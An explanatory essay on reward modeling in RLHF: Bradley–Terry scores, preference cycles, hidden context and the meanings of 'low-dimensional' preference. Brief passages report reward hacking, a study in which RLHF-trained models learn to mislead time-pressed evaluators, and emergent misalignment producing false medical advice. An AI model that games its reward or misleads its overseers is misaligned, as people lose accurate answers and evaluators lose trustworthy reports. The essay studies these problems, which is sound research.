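# Is human preference over text a smooth, low-dimensional function?

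## From choices between texts to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of text. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any response, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for success, such as writing a tactful email, because most people can still tell which of two emails is more tactful.

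The score is a function that takes a text and returns a single number. Researchers have not settled whether it depends on a handful of factors or on thousands, or whether it changes gradually as a text changes or jumps when one word changes.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Language models now make many of the comparisons people used to make, though Lambert reports that the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

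### Comparing two responses

In the basic task, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks which response is better. In many interfaces, the annotator also rates how much better it is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without a tie. Developers usually keep only which response was preferred for training, so strong and slight preferences look the same in the data.

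Annotators can also rank several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily because each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together.

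Other choices come from the public. On Compar:IA, a French government website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 of these votes in *What Wins a Vote?* and caution that such votes do not directly measure factual accuracy. Paid annotation has the same limit, because annotators pick one response over the other even when both are wrong.

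### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which converts any number into a probability. If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Arena rankings like Compar:IA's come from the same formula, but with a score for each language model instead of each text.

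The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same score gap and the contractors chose independently, 73% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.65, with each contractor picking the favored response 84% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real data mix near-ties with easy cases.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine score differences within a prompt but not whether a good recipe should score higher than a good poem.

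The model also links separate comparisons. If response A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C and should win 88% of the time. People's choices may not follow this pattern. People also disagree with one another, yet developers commonly fit one score to everyone's choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, liken this to assuming a single user who holds the population's average preference.

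### Inside a reward model

Fitting a separate score to each text works only for texts that someone has compared. A reward model extends the scores to new text. Its builders start from a trained language model, which encodes the prompt and response as a long vector of numbers, called the representation and written φ(x, y). Ordinarily the model's last layer turns such vectors into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The builders remove that layer and attach a reward head, usually a vector of weights w with one weight for each entry of the representation. The score is then

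r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y)

which means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results. In the common design, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes it, φ is the vector at the final token, after the network has processed the whole response. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, give its length for two small models: 2,048 entries in Google's Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

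Training gives each recorded choice a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts w, and usually the network beneath it, to reduce the average penalty.

Together, the two formulas imply that the gap between two responses' scores equals w·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)), so the response whose representation lies further along w gets the higher score. Luo and colleagues therefore treat a preference as a direction in the space of representations. Scoring is simple once φ has been computed, but the network that computes φ from the words can have billions of weights, and nothing in the design guarantees that similar texts get similar vectors.

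Once trained, the reward model is used in place of the annotators. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's output moves further from what it was before this training, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors.

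### Considered preference, recorded preference and the reward model

"Human preference over text" can refer to three things, and a claim about the shape of one may not hold for the others. Considered preference is which text a person would judge better after noticing everything relevant in both. Recorded preference is the choice an annotator made, including any made hastily or by mistake. The reward model is a function that developers fit to recorded preferences.

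Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. A standard upper limit for a single dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, which gives 180 milligrams. One response is warm and neatly formatted, but it recommends 400 milligrams because it multiplied 15 milligrams by the child's weight in pounds. The other gives the right figure in one curt sentence. A parent who noticed the error would want the curt response, so that is the considered preference. An annotator hurrying through many pairs misses the error, finds the warm response more helpful and clicks on it, and the click becomes the recorded preference.

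Which response the reward model scores higher depends on the rest of its training data. If annotators mostly chose warm, tidy answers, it may score the 400-milligram response higher by 1, which means it predicts that 73% of annotators would choose that response. If enough annotators checked the doses in other pairs, it may score the curt answer higher, contradicting a choice in its training data.

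Evidence on how often people miss such errors is mixed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lay participants rated answers to medical questions. They rated AI answers that physicians had graded as low in accuracy about as high as doctors' own answers. But participants rated answers one at a time rather than choosing between pairs, and the low-accuracy group included answers that physicians had mostly marked "maybe", not "no". In another study of AI medical advice, *But it sounded confident*, participants often recognized inaccurate advice, and they trusted it less.

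Outside medicine, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. Factual errors also lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did. The models in the study are now old, but the findings are at least as much about the readers as about the models.

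*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws a closely related distinction between three kinds of reward. The "oracle reward" is what developers truly want, which in practice is established by experts with no time limit. The "human reward" comes from individuals short of time, and the training reward is an automatic proxy for the human reward. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with a crude proxy that approved any program that passed two simple tests (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). The correlation between students' verdicts was 0.63. The study used ten students and a hand-built proxy instead of a learned reward model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

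A considered preference may also not exist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions. Those ratings are unlikely to reflect a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct such judgments on the spot, especially on questions of value, but that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses rest on stable preferences. The paracetamol pair is probably one of these, since the choice is easy for anyone who sees the error.

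### Three techniques for studying representations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first few directions cover nearly all the variation, a few numbers per vector describe the set almost as well as thousands would. Luo and colleagues apply PCA to the differences between the representations of chosen and rejected responses, and use each resulting direction as a separate reward head.

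A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of features from examples and rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of them. Its training penalizes both errors in rebuilding the vector and the use of many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name what they have in common, such as an apology or a numbered list.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a response, such as whether it contains a factual error, from a model's representation of that response. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the representation contains information about the property, but the reward head may not use it.

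### Dimension and smoothness

Roughly, human preference over text is low-dimensional if a few factors account for it. In that case, a short weighted list of factors, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, would predict most choices between texts. "Low-dimensional" has several senses, and a preference can be low-dimensional in one sense but not another.

Preference is smooth if small changes to a text change the preference for it only a little. In the warm paracetamol answer, correcting 400 to 180 changes two digits. For an attentive parent, that correction turns a dangerous response into the better of the pair, but the hurried annotator would have clicked on it either way. Considered and recorded preference can therefore differ in smoothness on the same edit. Any general claim about smoothness also needs a definition of a "small" change to a text.

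Both properties affect how much data a reward model needs. Comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Even a large dataset covers a tiny share of the texts that a language model could write, so the reward model has to generalize from the pairs it has. How far it can generalize depends on whether, for example, a choice between two recipes carries any information about a choice between two legal summaries.

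They also bear on reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without making the text better by considered preference. A language model in training can produce high-scoring text that no annotator has seen. How much the score and considered preference can differ on such text depends on the shape of both.

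## Whether preference is a single function at all

Asking how many factors a score depends on, or how smoothly it changes, assumes that each text has a score. That is true only if people's preferences are consistent in a particular way.

Suppose a person compares every pair in a finite set of texts. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) states the standard theorem that scores can reproduce the person's choices if and only if the person has an answer for every pair and the answers are transitive. Transitive means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Each text's score can then be the number of other texts it beats. If C beats A instead, the three texts form a cycle and no scores can work, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

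The Bradley–Terry model must fit the choice probabilities as well as the ranking. The difference between two texts' scores equals the log-odds of choosing the first over the second, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice. According to *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), the model fits exactly if and only if the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero for every three texts. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for each of A over B, B over C and A over C. The ranking is A, B, C, but the log-odds of C over A are −1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and no Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly.

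A reward model takes only the prompt and response as inputs, so a single score can predict choices exactly only if they don't depend on who is choosing or what that person has in mind.

People don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. Such random variation is compatible with a score. If participants favored one response in each pair with a fixed probability of 80%, they would repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2²). A single score may not be enough if the probability itself shifts, for example because someone cares more about tone on Monday and accuracy on Thursday.

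### A cycle of three responses

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a minimal example of a cycle. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 2/3, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 2/3, and response 3 beats response 1 with probability 2/3. Each choice has log-odds of ln 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any score r,

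(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. Its average penalty is 0.057 higher than that of a model that predicts the true probabilities.

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century. Suppose three people compare a quick recipe, a cheap one and a healthy one. The first person ranks them quick, cheap, healthy; the second, cheap, healthy, quick; and the third, healthy, quick, cheap. Two of the three prefer quick to cheap, two prefer cheap to healthy, and two prefer healthy to quick.

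One person can also produce a cycle by changing criteria between comparisons. In Amidei's example, an annotator compares two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third pair on fluency. Amidei notes that this tends to happen with very general criteria, such as overall quality.

### What a richer representation changes

A reward model must give the same score to any two responses with the same representation. Dong and colleagues ask how this affects its excess loss, meaning how much higher its average penalty is than that of a model that knew the pooled probability for every pair. They prove that

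excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

To separate the two terms, they average the pooled probabilities within each group of pairs that the representation doesn't distinguish. The embedding loss ("embedding" is their word for the representation) measures how far the true probabilities are from these averages. The agreement cost measures how far the averages are from the probabilities predicted by the score. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra penalty for predicting one probability when another is true.

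In the example, the three responses have two binary features each: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the representation keeps only the first feature, responses 1 and 3 become identical. Response 2 usually beats one of them and usually loses to the other, so its average win rate against them is 50%. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, and the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. Keeping both features eliminates the embedding loss but restores the cycle, so the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

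Adding detail to a representation is sure to shrink the embedding loss only if the representations are nested, meaning that the larger one separates every pair of responses that the smaller one separates. Adding coordinates to a fixed vector produces nested representations. Representations from two separately trained networks may not be nested, in which case the larger one could merge responses that the smaller one kept apart. The agreement cost comes from pooling raters. If one person who followed the Bradley–Terry model made all the choices, a representation that separated every response would have no agreement cost.

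Dong and colleagues tested this on the datasets Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human choices between chatbot answers). As the dimension of the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. They report that their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension on Jester and Sushi, and that this "may be" true on MT-Bench, but they give no figures for the best dimension or for how much it helped.

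These results are weak evidence that richer representations make reward models worse. With nested representations, a flexible reward head can compute any score from the richer one that it could from the coarser one, so adding detail can't raise the best achievable total. If the total rose in the experiments, the likely cause is the fitting, such as gradient descent stopping short of the best scores. Overfitting to a small dataset is a separate risk. Jester and Sushi also can't reveal cycles in one person's preferences, because choices derived from one person's ratings or ranking are automatically transitive.

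### How often people's choices form cycles

Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, had crowdworkers judge which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 pages each, or 220 triples of pages per query, and collected at least three judgments per pair. After majority voting, 96% of triples were transitive. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, found almost the same rate, 96.2%, in 892 triples of short written arguments with about 16 annotators per pair. But they paired only arguments whose individual quality ratings differed by at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, which makes cycles less likely.

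Amidei calculates that coin flips would make 75% of triples transitive, so these percentages are weaker evidence of consistent preferences than they seem. Still, the 4% of triples that form cycles is about a sixth of the 25% expected by chance.

Even that 4% may be noise. Suppose Bradley–Terry scores were exactly right, three texts were spaced 1 point apart, and three independent voters judged each pair. Majority votes would still form a cycle about 6% of the time.

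Cycles within one person's preferences seem rarer. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study by Carterette and colleagues in which six trained judges each compared all the pairs in a triple, and 99% of triples were transitive. That study was also about document relevance. Choices between chatbot responses involve more criteria, so they may produce more cycles.

Judgments appear less transitive when ties are allowed. When Hui and Berberich let workers call two pages equivalent, only 75% of triples were transitive, and only 32% of those with two or more ties were. This is only weak evidence against a single score, because A may be better than B, and B better than C, by amounts too small to notice, while the difference between A and C is noticeable.

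*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each rater ranks the responses uniformly at random, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But real rankings are far from random. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections had a candidate who beat every other candidate head to head, as did 73.6% of 22,309 online polls. There could still be cycles among the other candidates.

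Language models' choices also form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), and researchers disagree about why. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) treats most of them as noise, because removing them improved results on several tasks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes them to a mixture of several rankings, each consistent on its own.

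### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling can distort a score even when there are no cycles. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they use. They prove that a Bradley–Terry score fitted to such data ranks texts by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a text beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a score that can take any value for any text.

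When raters' preferences are pooled into a Borda count, a text's score depends partly on which other texts are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. B gets the higher score even though most raters prefer A to B, but if C is removed, A gets the higher score.

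The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low, although a minority badly needs it. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. The score does rank texts by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every text.

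Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured hidden context in a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, and calculated how much of the variation in scores the text explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together.

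An ordinary reward model trained on both halves was worse at rejecting harmful answers than one trained on harmlessness alone. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model. Predicting a distribution of scores for each response and judging the response by the low end reduced the 25% to 13%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points.

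Another remedy is to make the rater an input, which gives each person their own scoring function. This accounts for disagreement between people, but not for cycles in one person's preferences.

### Preference models without a single score

Some models can represent cycles directly. One design takes both responses as input and predicts which will win, but it needs a separate run for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each response a vector. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a response with vector (a₁, a₂) beats one with vector (b₁, b₂) are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If the second number is 1 for every response, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Three responses evenly spaced around a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next, and a circle of the right size reproduces the 2/3 cycle exactly, so two numbers per text may be enough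 for some preferences that one number can't represent.

The vector model was 100% accurate on artificial preference cycles built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, while the Bradley–Terry model was 50% to 63% accurate. This shows that the vector model can represent cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show how often people have them.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic term of this kind to an ordinary score. The table gives average accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks, using the best vector size in each case.

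| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | Vector model | Score plus cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B (Huang and colleagues) | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B (Huang and colleagues) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

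Most of the gains are small, and they may have little to do with cycles. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks a known better response above worse ones, and a single score could in principle do this perfectly. Huang and colleagues also found that their cyclic term had probably captured some of the ordinary ranking.

Without a single score, there may be no best response, so training needs a different goal. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the recipes, that means giving each one a third of the time.

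### A score as an approximation

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are partly cyclic but uses a Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. The low rates of cycles and the small benchmark gains support this choice. The approximation is probably worse for subjective prompts, where, according to the paper, cycles are more common. It also does not address the Pell Grant problem, where a score can fit the choices perfectly and still neglect the minority.

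Measuring the shortfall would require a purpose-built dataset. Researchers would sample triples of responses, have many people judge all three pairs, and have each person repeat some judgments. They could then split the log-odds into a part that scores can fit and a cyclic remainder. In the earlier example with log-odds of 1, 1 and 1, the best-fitting scores have gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, and the cyclic part accounts for 11% of the total squared log-odds. In the 2/3 cycle, the cyclic part accounts for the entire total.

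Noise also creates cyclic remainders, so the result needs to be compared with the remainder in votes simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes per pair. Doing the analysis for each person and then for the pool would show how much of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people. Most preference datasets have too little overlap between annotators for this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset with more overlap, in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts.

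## What "low-dimensional" can mean

The claim that preference is low-dimensional can refer to at least six quantities.

| Quantity | What it counts | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Independent patterns in a table of raters' scores for texts | Count the patterns needed to predict scores left out of the fit |
| Score directions | Directions in the representation φ that affect the score | Find the direction in which the score rises fastest at many texts, and count how many are independent |
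| Named features | Items with non-zero weight on a list such as accuracy, length and tone | Fit a model with a penalty on non-zero weights |
| Intrinsic dimension | Independent ways in which the texts themselves vary | Compare distances between neighboring representations |
| Trained parameters | Numbers that must change for a model to learn the preference | Train fewer and fewer numbers until performance drops |
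| Description length | Bits in the shortest program that computes the preference | No exact method exists, but the size of any program that computes it is an upper limit |

### The rank of a table of scores

Suppose each row of a table holds one rater's scores for a set of texts. If the table has rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same list of scores. If it has rank r, r numbers per rater and r numbers per text are enough to rebuild the table.

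Rank reflects how raters differ from one another, not how complicated each rater's judgment is. If ten historians gave identical scores to a set of essays, the table would have rank 1, even if each score depended on hundreds of facts.

A simple preference can also produce a high rank. For example, raters might care only about length, but each have a different ideal length and deduct one point for every 100 words a text is above or below it.

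| Rater's ideal | 100-word text | 200-word text | 300-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 200 words | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 300 words | −2 | −1 | 0 |

This table has rank 3, the highest possible for its size. Fifty raters with fifty different ideal lengths, scoring texts of those lengths, would produce a table of rank 50. Yet the preference involves only one named feature, length, and its rule can be stated in one sentence.

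### Why one direction is always enough

A linear reward head computes the score w·φ(x, y), which depends only on the component of φ along w. In Gemma-2B, φ can move in 2,047 independent directions perpendicular to w without changing the score. This is true of every linear reward head, whatever preference it has learned, so it is not evidence that preference is simple.

The complexity is in φ. Suppose people prefer valid proofs to invalid ones, and one entry of φ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. A reward head with a single non-zero weight could then rank every valid proof above every invalid one, but the network would have to check each proof to compute that entry. Designers of reward functions rely on being able to put complexity in the features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) assumes a linear reward, citing Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that linear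 functions are generally sufficient because the features can capture the nonlinearities.

Counting directions is more informative when many people's scores share one φ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models preferences this way, with a separate weight vector for each type of person. If the weight vectors of 1,000 people all lay in the same five-dimensional subspace, five directions of φ would account for everyone's scores, and the raters-by-texts table would have rank at most 5. The linear model doesn't guarantee this, so it would be an empirical finding about how people differ.

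### Few factors in each comparison, many overall

The number of named features needed depends on which ones are on the list. If "overall quality" is on it, one feature may be enough. A checklist with 100 items worth one point each has 100 features, but the total score is a single direction in the space of answers.

The number of dimensions also depends on the range of prompts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes each comparison by a set of qualities and a weight for each, and lets both depend on the prompt and the two responses. In one of its examples, a human critic faults an answer about the French Revolution for historical inaccuracies. In another, the critic faults a message to a friend who has lost a job for minimizing the friend's pain. Each choice depends on only one or two qualities, but those qualities differ between the two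 examples.

The local dimension is the number of features that matter in one comparison, and the global dimension is the number that matter across all prompts. Suppose there are 200 kinds of prompt and three features matter for each. If accuracy and clarity matter for every kind and the third feature is different for each, the global dimension is 202. If no two kinds share a feature, it is 600. The local dimension is 3 in both cases. A study that uses only one kind of prompt could therefore find three features and miss all those that matter only for other kinds.

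Wang and colleagues argue that a Bradley–Terry reward model handles this variation badly. For instance, if most preferred responses in a dataset are detailed, the model may reward detail even where it is irrelevant. This risk comes more from the training data than from using a single score. The model takes the prompt as input, so it can in principle weight accuracy heavily for a dosage question and warmth heavily for a condolence message. A single score can fail when the weights also depend on which two responses are being compared, because preferences can then form cycles.

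### The dimension of the texts

Intrinsic dimension describes the texts, not the preference. One number, the distance along the road, is enough to specify a position on a winding mountain road, even though the road passes through three-dimensional space. Texts may also lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than φ has entries. One way to estimate the surface's dimension is to count a point's neighbors within some radius, then double the radius and count again. The count roughly doubles on a line, quadruples on a plane and grows by a factor of 2^d in d dimensions.

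Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, treated each text as a cloud of points, one per token, where each point is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. The clouds' average intrinsic dimension was about 8 for scientific writing and up to 10.5 for fiction and opinion. They had discarded texts with estimates outside the range 2 to 18, which partly explains why the results are so close together. They also inferred that a flat space would need about 60 dimensions to contain a cloud, which suggests the clouds are strongly curved. PCA fits a flat space to the data, so it can give a much higher dimension than a local estimate.

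People choose between whole responses, so how texts are arranged relative to one another is more relevant. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) represented each short excerpt as one point and estimated the dimension around it from its 1,000 nearest neighbors among 15,000 other excerpts. In all three models they tested, the average estimated dimension rose from the early layers to the middle ones. They caution that the estimates also depend on the reference texts, the number of neighbors and the estimator, so no single figure can be given as the dimension of text. A reward model has to rank competing answers to one prompt, and neither study measured the variation among such answers.

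Even if that variation were small, the preference could be complicated. Answers to a hard mathematics question might differ only in the final number, which makes the set of answers one-dimensional, but picking the right number could take a long proof.

### Small updates to large models

Training very few numbers can greatly improve a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model's weights and adds fixed random adjustments to them. The 13 numbers set how much of each adjustment to add, and many parts of the network share these numbers.

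Supervised training of the same 13 parameters on example solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations must also learn their irrelevant details, while a reward indicates more clearly what matters. So the number of parameters needed depends on the training method as well as the task.

The number of dimensions also depends on which parameters training can change. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports the smallest possible update to a Qwen2.5-7B model under three methods. The minimum is about 2.5 million parameters for LoRA (the standard way to train a small add-on to a frozen model), 196 for LoRA-XS (a compact variant), and one for TinyLoRA.

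These experiments used problems with checkable answers, so they aren't direct evidence about preference. But they show how a tiny update can depend on a huge model. The 13 numbers adjust a model that could already solve most of the problems, and can't themselves contain the rules of arithmetic. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training.

The length of the update's description depends on what the recipient already has. For someone who has the model and TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices, the update takes 26 bytes to describe. For someone who has neither, the description must also include the model's 7.6 billion weights, or about 15 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's compression to derive guarantees about how well the trained model will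 do on new problems, but those guarantees take the original model as given.

### The "elephant" objection

This difference was central to an exchange on the forum LessWrong. The post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because evolution shaped motivation through a few narrow channels, and that learning them would otherwise take an impractical amount of data.

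One commenter cited further evidence from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one bad behavior, such as writing bad code, also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's representation often control this change. The commenter inferred that an extremely small subspace underlies the model's understanding of morality.

Another commenter replied that a model probably also has only one or very few directions for "elephant". Nobody could use a single number to explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them. The elephant direction, like the one for goodness, works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

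The first commenter largely agreed, saying that the concept itself is presumably stored in the weights. But the concept can't be enormous, the commenter added, because a model with 8 billion parameters fits a decent approximation of goodness, along with everything else it stores, into 8 gigabytes.

The elephant reply is right about description length. The 8-gigabyte limit is valid but very loose, about 300 million times the size of the 26-byte update. It also applies to the model's version of goodness, which may differ from considered preference.

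The single direction still matters in practice because, if a pretrained model already represents goodness well, preference training only has to find that direction, which is far easier than building the concept from scratch. Emergent misalignment suggests that models link good and bad behavior across very different topics. It is harder to tell whether training finds goodness or something that usually accompanies it, such as sounding helpful, since both could be single directions and recorded preferences might not distinguish them.

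The first commenter also imagined running PCA on people's rankings of possible actions, and guessed that fewer than ten factors would explain most of the variation. Even if that is true, those factors could leave out something important. Suppose differences in style have a standard deviation of 1 point, and one response in 1,000 contains a dangerous error that lowers its score by 5 points. A response with the error would lose nearly every comparison with one that lacks it. But the errors account for only 2.4% of the variance in scores, so an analysis that kept just enough factors to explain 95% of the variance could drop them.

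### How sparse data can hide rank

Rank is the quantity researchers can estimate most directly from people's judgments, but those judgments fill only a small part of the table. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) defines the minimal rank of an incomplete table as the lowest rank of any complete table that matches the known entries. The paper studies reward models that steer a language model one token at a time, so each row of its table is the beginning of a text, each column is a possible next token and each entry is a reward. The same algebra applies to a table of raters and texts.

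In their simplest example, each row has one known entry:

```
1 ? ?        1 1 1
? 4 ?   →    4 4 4
? ? 3        3 3 3
```

Copying each known entry across its row gives a table of rank 1. The true table might have rank 3, but we couldn't tell from these data. The true table does have rank 1 if each token gets the same reward whatever comes before it, because all the rows are then identical.

Rewards that depend on context can require full rank. Troshin and colleagues imagine a rule about full names, with first names as rows and last names as columns. Each first name earns a reward of 1 with its matching last name and 0 with the last names earlier in the list. The other combinations are unknown:

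```
1 ? ?
0 1 ?
0 0 1
```

Whatever numbers replace the question marks, the determinant is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the rank is 3. The same pattern forces full rank at any size, even though nearly half the entries are missing in a large table. So whether missing entries allow a low rank depends partly on which ones are missing.

Missing entries usually make a table easier to fit with low rank. Troshin and colleagues prove that if a random square table is missing one entry, some value for that entry almost always brings the rank below full. For example, if the first row is 1, 2 and the second is 3, ?, filling the gap with 6 makes the second row three times the first.

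Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015), in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, work out how many entries are needed to determine a low-rank table. If the table contains raters' scores for texts, a rater who has scored only r texts provides no information about the shared rank-r pattern, because r adjustable numbers can fit r scores exactly. Each further score adds at most one constraint, and a rank-r pattern across d texts has r(d − r) unknowns. For rank 10 and 1,000 texts, that is 9,900 unknowns, so 500 raters would each have to score at least 30 texts. Noise in the scores would increase that number.

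Recording choices instead of scores hides even more. Suppose 1,000 raters each like exactly one of 1,000 texts, and no two like the same one. A table with 1 for "like" and 0 for "dislike" has rank 1,000. But if any positive score counts as "like" and any negative score as "dislike", a table of rank 3 is enough. One can place the texts around a circle and draw a straight line for each rater that separates their favorite from the rest. *Nonparametric Trace Regression in High Dimensions via Sign Series Representation* (2021) proves that rank 3 is enough for such a table of any size. The lowest rank that reproduces the signs is called the sign rank. *Revealed Preference Dimension via Matrix Sign Rank* (2018) proves that the dimension needed to explain a pattern of revealed preferences is one less than the sign rank of a related table.

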